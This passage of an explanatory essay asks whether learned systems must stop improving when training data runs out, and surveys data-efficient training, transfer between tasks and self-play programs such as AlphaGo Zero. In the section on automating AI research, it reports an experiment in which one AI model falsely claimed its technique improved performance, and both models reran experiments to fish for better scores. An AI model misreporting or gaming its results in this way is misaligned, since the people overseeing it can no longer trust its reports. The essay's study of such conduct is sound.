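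A group of five networks is arguably not the same kind of system as one network. But Kim and colleagues also trained a single small network on the original text plus text written by a group of eight networks. It kept 83% of the group's advantage and was no larger than any network in the group. Lower loss also came with better answers. On three question-answering tests, the best group beat the best conventionally trained network by about 9% on average.

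Kim and colleagues report an even larger gain for an existing language model that they trained further on mathematical text. A group of eight networks trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on average, while a single network trained on all 73 billion scored 39.2%. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the single network used another team's settings. In their own tests, smaller training batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

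### Contests with a text budget

Several contests now limit all entrants to the same amount of text. The oldest is BabyLM, whose main divisions allow at most 100 million or 10 million words. Entrants may make at most ten passes over the text but can use as much computation as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word division was a network that fills in hidden words, trained with a method that changed which words to hide as learning went on. The 2026 contest added a division for English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). Song, Qian and colleagues ran a separate contest limited to 102 million Chinese words (*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*, 2026).

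The organisers chose 100 million words because children learn a language from less than that. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Winners of the first contest beat Llama 2 on the contest's own tests, even though Llama 2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens. These tests focus on grammar and language understanding, so a small model can do well without knowing much about the world.

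NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest that began in 2026, allows 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited time. Within a few weeks, qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency. A group of networks with 18 billion weights in total, or 180 per token of text, matched an ordinary network trained on a billion tokens. Entrants test repeatedly on the same held-out text, so luck and selection may account for some of the gain. The result still fits Kim and colleagues' finding, since it also relies on averaging many networks.

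### Gains that shrink

Published improvements often disappear when researchers re-test them. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many proposed changes to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and found that most did not help much. Those that did were mainly small changes or had been developed in the same software the team used.

Comparisons between methods are often unfair because researchers spend weeks tuning their own method and leave the older one at its default settings. In 2017 Gábor Melis and colleagues at DeepMind carefully tuned the LSTM, a network design from 1997, on a standard collection of about a million words. It beat newer architectures that were supposed to have replaced it. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues found a similar effect in 2025 with optimisers, the rules that turn slopes of the loss into changes to the weights. Inventors of new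 optimisers had claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the usual one. After equal tuning, the best were about 1.4 times as fast for a network with 100 million weights and only 1.1 times as fast for one with 1.2 billion.

These studies often shift credit from new designs to better settings, but they support P2 and P3 less than one might expect, because tuning an old architecture is also a change of method with the data fixed. The total improvement remains. Melis's LSTM reached a perplexity of about 58 on the same text where a well-known LSTM from 2014, with more weights, had reached 78.

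The dependence on size is harder to dismiss. The optimisers' advantage shrank as networks grew, and so did the benefit of adding convolutions to transformers. But *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* reports that algorithms introduced between 2012 and 2023 brought larger benefits as training used more computation. In the underlying study, which its author helped to conduct, most of this growth came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. The study measured savings in computation, though, which may not match savings in data.

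Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the advantage held. The largest training sets in 2024 were several thousand times bigger, and nobody has published a comparable test at that size. A developer with 10 trillion tokens could hardly afford to train ten oversized networks on them.

### The ceiling

Even the best method must stop somewhere if the data never changes. Kim and colleagues estimated where by fitting a formula to the best loss that each method reached with D tokens:

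loss = A/D^α + E

E is again the unavoidable loss, and α is the rate at which more text helps. All three methods had nearly the same E, about 1.9, and nearly the same α, about 0.23. They differed mainly in A. If E and α really are the same, a better method is worth a constant multiple of the data:

gain in data efficiency = (A of the old method / A of the new method)^(1/α)

At 200 million tokens, the changes reduced the avoidable loss (the loss above 1.9) by roughly a third, from about 1.85 to 1.27. Because α is small, achieving the same reduction with more data would take about five times as much text. Some of the remaining avoidable loss comes from facts and patterns that do not appear in those 200 million tokens, and no training method can recover those from the text alone.

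It is an open question how much of the remainder a better method could remove. The predicted limit of 3.43 applied to one way of training a single network, and three smaller networks together went below it. Another method could likewise go below the limit of 3.17. How children learn suggests that there is plenty of room for improvement, though they also see, touch and ask questions, and they start with a brain that evolution has shaped.

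The ceiling also depends on what the designers build in. LeCun's architecture contained two correct assumptions about images, and a designer who knew more about handwriting could add more. In the extreme case, someone could set the right weights at the start and need no data. So fixed data limits improvement only if what people add through the method is also limited.

### How much theory the designers had

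According to P3, redesign requires an explanation of how the system works. The designers in these cases had several kinds of explanation, but hardly ever one of the trained weights. LeCun reasoned from the properties of images, and the AlphaFold team from geometry and evolution. Kaiming He and colleagues started from a puzzling measurement, found a simple argument about what deeper networks should be able to do, and tested a remedy. Kim and colleagues searched for good settings by changing one at a time and keeping what worked. They could cite mathematical results that strong enough weight decay should make larger models better, but those results concern much simpler models than theirs.

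The accepted theory of a method was sometimes wrong. *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k* (2022) reports that a few small changes and standard data augmentation were enough for a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet to reach 80% accuracy. Many researchers had believed that such training required elaborate regularization.

Wang and colleagues' experiments show how much this work relies on trial and error. They took components that had helped other transformers and tested them separately and together. Two of these were a learned scaling factor for each layer's output and a kind of gate popular in language models. Their base model scored 83.86% without either. Adding only the scaling factor raised accuracy to 84.16%, and adding only the gate raised it to 83.94%, but adding both lowered it to 83.70%. Wang and colleagues suggested afterwards that the two components do similar jobs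 and together switch off too much of the signal. This explanation is plausible, but they had already made their choice based on the measurements. The smaller differences amount to only a few dozen test images, so they may be partly due to chance.

One of their components came from looking inside trained networks. Other researchers had noticed that vision transformers develop abnormal spikes of activity in patches of plain background, and had added a few extra slots, called registers, for the network to use instead. In the base model, adding registers in their original form lowered accuracy from 84.02% to 83.90%. Accuracy rose to 84.16% after Wang and colleagues changed how the registers encode position. Inspecting the network suggested a useful change, but making it work took more trials, and the gain was small compared with those from new recipes.

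A defender of P3 could fall back on the weaker claim that improving a method requires at least some understanding of it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that gives this some support. Epoch AI asked two AI models to invent a training technique for language models. The benchmark was a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each of the two had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access.

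GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique slowed training, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods it already knew. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model claimed it had. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Human researchers can fool themselves in much the same way when they compare a heavily tuned new method with an untuned old one.

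AI agents have done better when the goal was a single number they could check quickly. In an experiment by the company Prime Intellect, agents started from a script that took 3,290 steps to train a small language model to a set loss, and tried to reduce the number of steps. Most of the changes that worked were to the optimiser.

Epoch AI's result does not support P3, because people had already found the better method. It does suggest that a lot of trial and error is not enough without good judgement about what to try and which results to believe. Even GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human paper during training, only partly rebuilt the method. It got the best score of any model but still fell short of the original.

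## Transfer from other tasks and other data

A network can also get better at one task by training on another, which is called transfer. If Karpathy had trained his digit reader on handwritten letters before giving it the 7,291 digits, and it had then misread fewer unseen digits as a result, that would be transfer. Training it on 50,000 digits, as Karpathy also did, only adds data of the same kind. The boundary isn't sharp, since a handwritten O is nearly a zero, but researchers have reported transfer between things as different as poker and algebra.

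Transfer happens because a network can reuse features it learned for another task. Letters and digits contain the same strokes, so a network that had learned to detect strokes in letters could use the digits to learn how strokes combine. Even if the 7,291 digits were exhausted for a network that started from random weights, learning letters first could still reduce the error on unseen digits.

### Measuring transfer in characters of code

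Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, expressed the benefit of earlier training as an amount of data. They trained networks of many sizes to predict Python code. Some networks started from random weights, while others had first trained on English text. Each network trained until more training stopped helping, so it had exhausted the Python data in the sense relevant to P2.

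When Python data was scarce, networks that started from random weights soon stopped improving, and making them larger didn't help. Networks trained on text first kept improving with size on the same Python data.

The researchers then asked how much more Python a network of the same size, starting from random weights, would have needed to do equally well. They called this the effective data transferred and found that it roughly followed a formula:

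D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

- **D_T** is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python.
- **D_F** is the amount of Python the network actually trained on after the text.
- **N** is the number of weights, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of words.
- **k**, **α** and **β** are constants fitted to the experiments. α gives how quickly the benefit grows with more Python, and β how quickly it grows with a larger network.

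For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. A network with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python therefore gets

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

That is about 475 times the Python it trained on. For the same case, Hernandez and colleagues read a value of about 1,000 times off their graph, so the formula is only a rough fit. The table shows how the result changes with each quantity.

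| Earlier training | Weights | Python used | Effective data transferred | Multiple of Python used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 40 million | 0.3 million | 142 million | 475 |
| Text | 40 million | 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| Text | 400 million | 0.3 million | 341 million | 1,140 |
| Half text, half other code | 40 million | 0.3 million | 545 million | 1,820 |

Web text contains some Python, so the apparent transfer could be ordinary training on the target data. Before any deliberate training on Python, the larger text networks already predicted it about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of their text. Hernandez and colleagues then mixed that much Python into the text. If stray Python had explained the original result, this would have doubled the effective amount of Python. The effective amount rose 4.5 times, so they concluded that most of the original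 benefit came from the rest of the text.

Earlier training can also hurt performance. With more than 100 million characters of Python, networks with a million weights did worse if they had trained on text first. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, because the weights seemed stuck at values that suited text. They did not check whether better settings would have prevented it. Their formula covers only cases where the target data is scarce, and they tested it only on Python. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) models the loss directly from the number of earlier training steps and the amount of target data, instead of using equivalent data.

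### Mathematics, by copying or by trial and error

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether training a language model only on mathematics makes it better at other things. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, which has 14 billion weights, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. Two copies learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, which wrote long reasoning for one copy and short answers for the other. A third copy learned by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

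They tested each copy on mathematics, on other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical questions), and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions in a conversation. The figures are average scores out of 100.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation of long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
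| Imitation of short answers | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the base model's programming score from 29.7 to 40.6, while imitation lowered it to 21.9 in one copy and 23.5 in another. Some of the other gains may be less impressive than they look. On the planning test, the base model scored 10.7 and all three trained copies scored at least 65, which suggests that the base model had often failed to answer in the required form.

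Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Gains in mathematics carried over to other tasks more consistently in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained by imitation, which often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

Researchers call this kind of damage forgetting. The same weights serve many tasks, and when the training data covers only one of them, the loss doesn't reflect any decline on the others. Huan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it changes the model's internal activity less. On mathematics, their measure of the change was 8.5 for reinforcement learning and around 20 for the two copies trained by imitation. But the size of the change can't be the whole explanation, because on tasks that need little reasoning it was similar for reinforcement learning (36.9) and the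 copy that imitated long reasoning (38.2), although the first scored 53.2 and the second 21.1.

### Three simple games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models without any mathematics by having them play tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move, and the only reward came from the result of the game. The researchers then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science.

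The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion weights, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4. A copy that instead imitated 25,000 games played by a much larger model reached 39.7.

To see what carried over, Liu and colleagues had another language model look for habits of reasoning in the games and the mathematics solutions. Working through cases one by one appeared in 72% of games late in training and in 71% of solutions. Calculating the average outcome of a choice appeared in 78% of games but 28% of solutions, which makes sense because few mathematics problems involve bets.

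The gains were much smaller in models that had already had further training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 points, and a model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved by 1.4. Imitating the expert games made the latter slightly worse. So the games may mostly have taught the base models to apply mathematics they already knew. That would still be an improvement, but gains of this kind are limited by how much unused knowledge a model has.

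### Sequences about nothing

Data with no subject matter can help language models. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) generated sequences with simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or removing its duplicates, and trained models on them before ordinary data. With about 2 million of these tokens, a model needed 55% of the usual web text to reach the same loss. It needed 67% of the usual data for code and, with about 10 million of these tokens, 86% for mathematics.

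Smaller experiments give some idea of what the models learn. In one, a model had to find the right item in a list of 30 labelled values. Practising first on balanced brackets raised its accuracy from about 10% to 98%, perhaps because matching a closing bracket also means looking back for the right item. Across several such tasks, the benefit vanished when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the practice sequences. It also dropped sharply when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, so the benefit depended on how the weights were arranged, not just on their typical size.

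The evidence is less clear about which part of the network carries the benefit. Lee and colleagues found that most of the benefit of practising on cellular automata was in the attention layers, which fetch information from earlier in the sequence. Jiang and colleagues found the same for pure code, but for ordinary language the layers in between mattered more. They also joined the attention layers of one practised model to the remaining layers of another. After further training, the combined model averaged 89% on four small tasks, compared with 57% for a model without abstract practice. They chose the parts by testing them separately, without an explanation of what their weights did.

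The gains can be very narrow. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a simulated stack, a pile in which only the top item can be removed. The model had to follow a series of additions and removals and then list what was left. This practice made up about 1% of the training tokens and raised the score on one set of questions by up to 3.9 points out of 100, although the model predicted ordinary text no better. The improvement came on questions where each step needs the previous answer, such as where the founder of a company was born. Questions that compare two separate facts did not consistently benefit. The researchers also tried a queue, in which the oldest item is removed first. The model read identical instructions, but it did worse than a model with no practice.

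Stack practice helped most before the model had trained on any language. When it came after language training, it brought no average improvement on the questions and reduced accuracy in a separate test of four-step chains. So this method could not improve a finished model whose training text was exhausted, and someone would have to train a new network from the beginning.

Stern and colleagues found that better initial parameter values could erase the advantage of automata. They also found that their models forgot both artificial data and computer code once training switched to web text, even though code shares many words with web text. Including this earlier data in every batch prevented the forgetting but did not reliably improve text prediction.

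These results are compatible with lasting benefits from the stack. A network might lose the ability to follow a stack but keep features that help with chains of facts. Also, Stern and colleagues mainly measured text prediction, where Shinnick and colleagues' gains did not appear. But Stern and colleagues mostly found no overall gain on broader tests either. They point out that earlier studies had not varied the starting numbers, so Jiang and colleagues' reported savings might shrink against a better baseline.

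### The sum of all datasets

A defender of P2 can reply that transfer only moves the limit. Letters and digits together are just a larger dataset, and once a network has learned everything it can from every dataset, it has to stop improving.

A learned system cannot improve once its training data is exhausted if all the datasets and the training method are fixed. It also cannot learn a particular fact without a source that contains the information. For example, a network cannot learn when a certain bakery closes by training on poker, however much it plays.

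But general patterns don't have to come from an existing dataset. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started two small networks from random weights. One wrote short programs, a computer ran them, and the other learned to predict their output. The first network earned more reward for programs whose output moved the second further in the direction it had recently been learning. Neither trained on any natural data, though the researchers used some text and DNA to choose the settings. The second network still got steadily better at predicting web text, images and recorded speech. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) had already reported similar results with random programs, but in Cowsik and colleagues' comparison, training on random programs led to much slower improvement.

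They explain the result by splitting the usual data term in the formula for loss into two:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

E is again the unavoidable loss, N is the number of weights, and A, B, C and the exponents are constants. D_c is the amount of contingent information, or facts about the particular world the data comes from. D_u is the amount of universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, which many kinds of data share (epiplexity is one attempt to measure such structure). A computer can keep increasing D_u, which shrinks the last term towards zero, but the D_c term stays the same until new facts arrive. On this account, existing datasets together determine only part of the limit that remains.

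The formula is an interpretation, and the networks had fewer than 25 million weights. Cowsik and colleagues also took a network trained on the programs and trained it further on fixed sets of text, images and sound, repeating the data until the network barely improved. On sound, it reached a low loss after 320 million tokens, while a network with random starting weights needed 496 million to reach the same loss. The gap in loss between the two had narrowed considerably by the end of training, so transfer saved a lot of data in this experiment but did much less to lower the final limit.

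The defender's reply also weakens P2 considerably. P2 seemed to mean that a system stops improving when the data for its task runs out, and Hernandez and colleagues' networks are counterexamples to that. To save P2, the defender has to count all other data as data for the task, including poker games and lists of stack operations. It then becomes very hard to establish that the data is exhausted, because someone would have to rule out every other dataset, and the stack and queue results show that it is hard to tell from looking at a dataset whether it will help. The combined data also doesn't determine the limit by itself, since training on the same text and the same stack sequences in a different order gave different results.

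The reply is stronger in practice for the largest language models. In Stern and colleagues' experiments, abstract sequences no longer helped once a model had a billion tokens of text, presumably because the model learned the same patterns from the text. The largest models train on thousands of times as much text, so they may have little left to gain from sorting lists. The improvements from mathematics problems and games are harder to dismiss this way, because those models had already trained on enormous amounts of text and improved by practicing with a reward.

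## Self-play, where the rules supply the correction

Liu and colleagues trained language models on games of poker and tic-tac-toe that the models played against themselves. Go and chess programs have taken self-play much further. Some of the strongest learned without any human games, so they are a clear test of P1.

### From human games to none

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind built AlphaGo, its first strong Go program. The team first trained a network on 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server, until it could predict the player's next move 57% of the time. They then had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, training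 made its moves more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. With the same architecture and no more human games, the network went on to win more than 80% of its games against the version that had only imitated people.

AlphaGo also needed a network to estimate who was winning. When the researchers trained one on complete human games, it overfitted. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but have the same winner, so the network could memorise results. Its error was 0.19 on the training positions and never fell below 0.37 on unseen ones, so for this method the human games were exhausted in the sense P2 requires. The researchers then generated 30 million new positions, each from a different self-play game. A network trained on these had an error of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on unseen self-play positions.

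AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which trained without the human games used for earlier versions.

### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability for each move and an estimate, between −1 and 1, of how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. Training starts from random weights and repeats four steps:

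1. **Proposal.** The network assigns a probability to each move, for example 60% to A, 30% to B and 10% to C.
2. **Search.** The program simulates 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, and the network estimates the result from there. If B keeps leading to good positions, the search tries it more often. Suppose it tries A 200 times, B 1,300 times and C 100 times. Its own probabilities are then about 13%, 81% and 6%.
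3. **Result.** The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. **Training.** The training program adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move closer to those of the search, and its estimate moves closer to the actual result.

In the second step, each simulation chooses the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

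Q is the average estimate for the positions the search has reached through that move, and P is the network's probability for the move. N is the number of times the search has tried the move, T is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The search tries a move with a high P early, but the second term shrinks as N grows, so the choice depends more and more on how well the move has turned out.

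The fourth step lowers this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − (sum over all moves of π × log p) + weight decay

Here z is the result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the network's estimate of it, π is the search's probability for a move and p is the network's. The formula uses no human moves. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.64. The second term is 1.19 in the example with moves A, B and C, and would fall to 0.60 if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly.

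After every 1,000 training steps, the program tested the new network in 400 games against the best one so far. The new network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of the games. An equally strong network would do that by luck about 2% of the time.

### Why the network gets better

AlphaGo Zero's network plays much better with search than without it. In the final version, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. Each round of training therefore gives the network a stronger player to imitate, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

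Self-play can improve the network only if its estimates are related to who wins, and the results of the games ensure that they are. Late in a game, the search often reaches finished positions, which the rules score exactly, so the network probably learns to judge nearly finished games first. Those estimates then help it judge positions a few moves earlier, and so on back towards the opening.

AlphaGo Zero got very little of its final skill from outside information. The rules of Go fit on a page. The result of a game carries at most 1 bit, so the 4.9 million games in the first training run supplied at most about 0.6 megabytes. The rest of the skill came from computation. At about 150 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, the program examined roughly a trillion continuations. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the program learned what follows from the rules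 of Go and nothing about the rest of the world.

The engineers supplied a few things besides the rules. They matched the network's architecture to the board's grid, and they used rotated and reflected copies of each position, since neither change affects play in Go. They also adopted a scoring system designed for computers, because human scoring is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries.

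### The record in Go, chess and shogi

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version 100–0. A second run with a larger network lasted about 40 days and 29 million games of self-play. The resulting player won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same architecture and learning method but had started from human games and used some hand-designed inputs.

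The researchers also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture only on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Networks trained to imitate people can outplay them, as the chess networks of Zhang and colleagues did, but predicting human moves was the wrong target here because the move a professional would probably play need not be the best one.

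AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences of moves and later preferred variations that were new to professionals. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", long chases that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. Human players have since improved by studying the moves of such programs, according to work by Shin and colleagues cited in *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

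DeepMind then applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate network for each game with nearly identical settings and called the program AlphaZero. It no longer used rotated positions, since pawns move in only one direction, and it dropped the 400-game test for new networks. It surpassed the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo in under two, though 5,000 specialised processors were generating games in parallel.

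| Program | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | 100 | – | 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89 | – | 11 |
| AlphaZero, Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 60 | – | 40 |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |

Critics objected that Stockfish had a fixed one minute per move and too little memory. DeepMind answered in 2018 with a 1,000-game match under better conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

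The next program, MuZero, searched without a copy of the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict the consequences of moves, and it searched through these predictions instead of real positions. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a record on a collection of 57 Atari games.

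MuZero still relied on its environment for the current board and a list of legal moves before each real move, and for the result at the end of the game. A person could learn chess in the same way from a referee who refuses illegal moves and announces the winner. The rules still provide the correction, even though the learner never reads them.

One version of MuZero bears directly on P2. It searched positions from recorded play again with its latest network, which gave it better targets to learn from. With 200 million frames per Atari game, its median score was 731% of a human tester's, compared with 431% for the best earlier method given the same amount of play. The methods also differed in other ways, but a record of past games can evidently become useful again once the network that analyses it has improved.

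### Going round in circles

Self-play can also fail to make progress. Suppose a program that plays rock-paper-scissors starts out choosing mostly rock. Training against itself, it learns to choose paper, then scissors to beat paper, and then rock again. Every version beats the one before, but the last is no better than the first. DeepMind (2019) described this as an agent "chasing its tail" because it forgets how to beat its earlier versions.

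AlphaGo Zero's training showed no such swings, but they are a serious problem in StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build up economies and armies without seeing everything the other does. One strategy may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with this in their program AlphaStar by training a whole league of players:

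- **Main agents** played against themselves and against past members of the league, most often the ones they had trouble beating.
- **Main exploiters** played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

The league trained for 44 days and grew to almost 900 players because copies of past versions stayed in it. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

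In smaller tests, agents trained by plain self-play were almost as strong (Elo 1,519) as agents trained on a mixture of self-play and games against past versions (Elo 1,540). But the plain self-play agents forgot more, with an average win rate of 46% against their hardest past version, compared with 71% for the mixture. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the mixture's rating to 1,824.

AlphaStar is weaker evidence against P1 than AlphaGo Zero because it began by imitating human games, and imitation alone put it above 84% of players. In the smaller tests, an agent without human data reached a rating of only 149, on a scale where a program that never acts has 0. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft and uses them badly, and it is very unlikely to find the thousands of correct steps needed to use them well by chance. AlphaStar learned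 from human games that aircraft were worth building.

The league did not remove every weakness either. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not probe the same agent repeatedly. It later proved vulnerable to some unusual strategies. Researchers have also found weaknesses in strong Go programs.

### Games since AlphaStar

Self-play took longer to succeed in games with hidden information than in chess and Go. In Stratego, a board wargame, players cannot see which enemy piece is which. A DeepMind program ranked in the top three among human experts on a large online platform (DeepMind, 2022). *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a later program that surpassed the best human players. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) reported a program that surpassed the best human players at Fog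 of War chess, in which players see only part of the board, mainly through better search.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes the simplest recent method. In Generals.io, two players spread armies over a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. The researchers used no human games, no league and no reward except winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, a network with 15 million weights beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also beat an earlier program by two of the same researchers 22–1, though that program had needed expert games, extra rewards for good positions and several models trained together.

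Straka and colleagues deployed a running average of the network's weights, taken over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, instead of keeping a league. From round 4,000 on, the averaged network was about 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one. They suspect that the averaged network retains skill against opponents that the latest network no longer meets, but they have not shown this.

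Researchers had long assumed that games with hidden information called for algorithms built on game theory, according to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*. Carefully tuned general methods have now matched or beaten those algorithms on standard tests. The designers of these programs, like those of image networks, made progress while an accepted theory of their methods was wrong.

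They could not explain the finished networks either. Straka and colleagues examined their network's 56 attention heads, which decide which areas of the map to combine, and found that most had no clear function. One head seemed to track the hidden enemy base. After the armies had met but before the base was visible, it focused on the right area or a neighbouring one in 79% of turns. The researchers looked into this out of curiosity and did not use it to improve the program.

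### What self-play needs

These games have exact rules, so a computer can play them without a human referee. They also have a clear result, although an untrained player may need help to reach one. On a full-sized Generals.io map, a random player rarely finds the enemy base, so Straka and colleagues first placed the bases two to six steps apart and gradually increased the distance.

Self-play also requires games to run quickly. The researchers wrote a simulator that can advance 42.8 million game turns per second on one graphics processor. If each game took an hour, as it might between two people, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games of Go would take about 560 years to play one after another.

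Finally, the opponent has to be about as strong as the learner. A player who wins half the time gets 1 bit of information from each result, while one who wins 1% of the time gets about 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the same. A beginner who faces only champions loses whether they make good moves or bad ones. A copy of the learner is a suitable opponent from the first game and remains so as the learner improves.

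### Whether the data ever ran out

A defender of the argument can reply that every game of self-play is new data, so the data was never exhausted and P2 is not refuted. This is correct for AlphaGo Zero, which always trained on its latest 500,000 games. But the defender faces the same choice as with any program that produces its own experience. If the games count as training data, the data need not run out, and if they don't, P1 is false.

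Improvement through self-play can still reach a limit. A program soon learns to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and after that more games can't improve it. Go must have a limit of this kind too, since every position has a best move, but that limit comes from the game rather than from a shortage of recorded games.

Whether the conclusion holds depends on what "improve" means. If it means improvement in a frozen model, the conclusion is true of the weights but not quite of the player, which combines those weights with search. MuZero trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move in Go, yet with its weights fixed it played better when given up to 10 seconds. If "improve" means that a better method produces a better system, AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 victory over AlphaGo Lee and the progress in Generals.io both refute the conclusion. If it means improvement through new experience, the conclusion does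 not apply while self-play still produces something to learn.

### Experience without a scoreboard

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want to extend this kind of learning far beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data in mathematics, programming and science is close to its limit, and that imitation cannot produce discoveries nobody has made. They suggest that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and would have needed to test its ideas against the world to do better.

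Silver and Sutton also object to the common practice of having people rate a model's answers. If raters judge a plan before anyone has tried it, the model cannot learn a strategy that is better than the raters realise. They want rewards to come from consequences instead. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. These systems would learn over months or years from one continuous stream of experience.

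One objection to this approach is that most real-world problems don't come with a score. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement learning did not move beyond simulators with exact rewards to open-ended problems. They propose adding a second network that chooses and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. The user can correct this network by saying how satisfied they are.

That would help, but choosing the measurements is a large part of the problem. A drug can lower someone's heart rate without making them fitter, and a student can pass a Spanish exam without being able to hold a conversation. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog post that otherwise agrees with Silver and Sutton's direction, asks which observations should count as reward and what should happen when they conflict. The user's satisfaction is again a human judgement, but it has the advantage over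 rating a plan in advance that it comes after the consequences.

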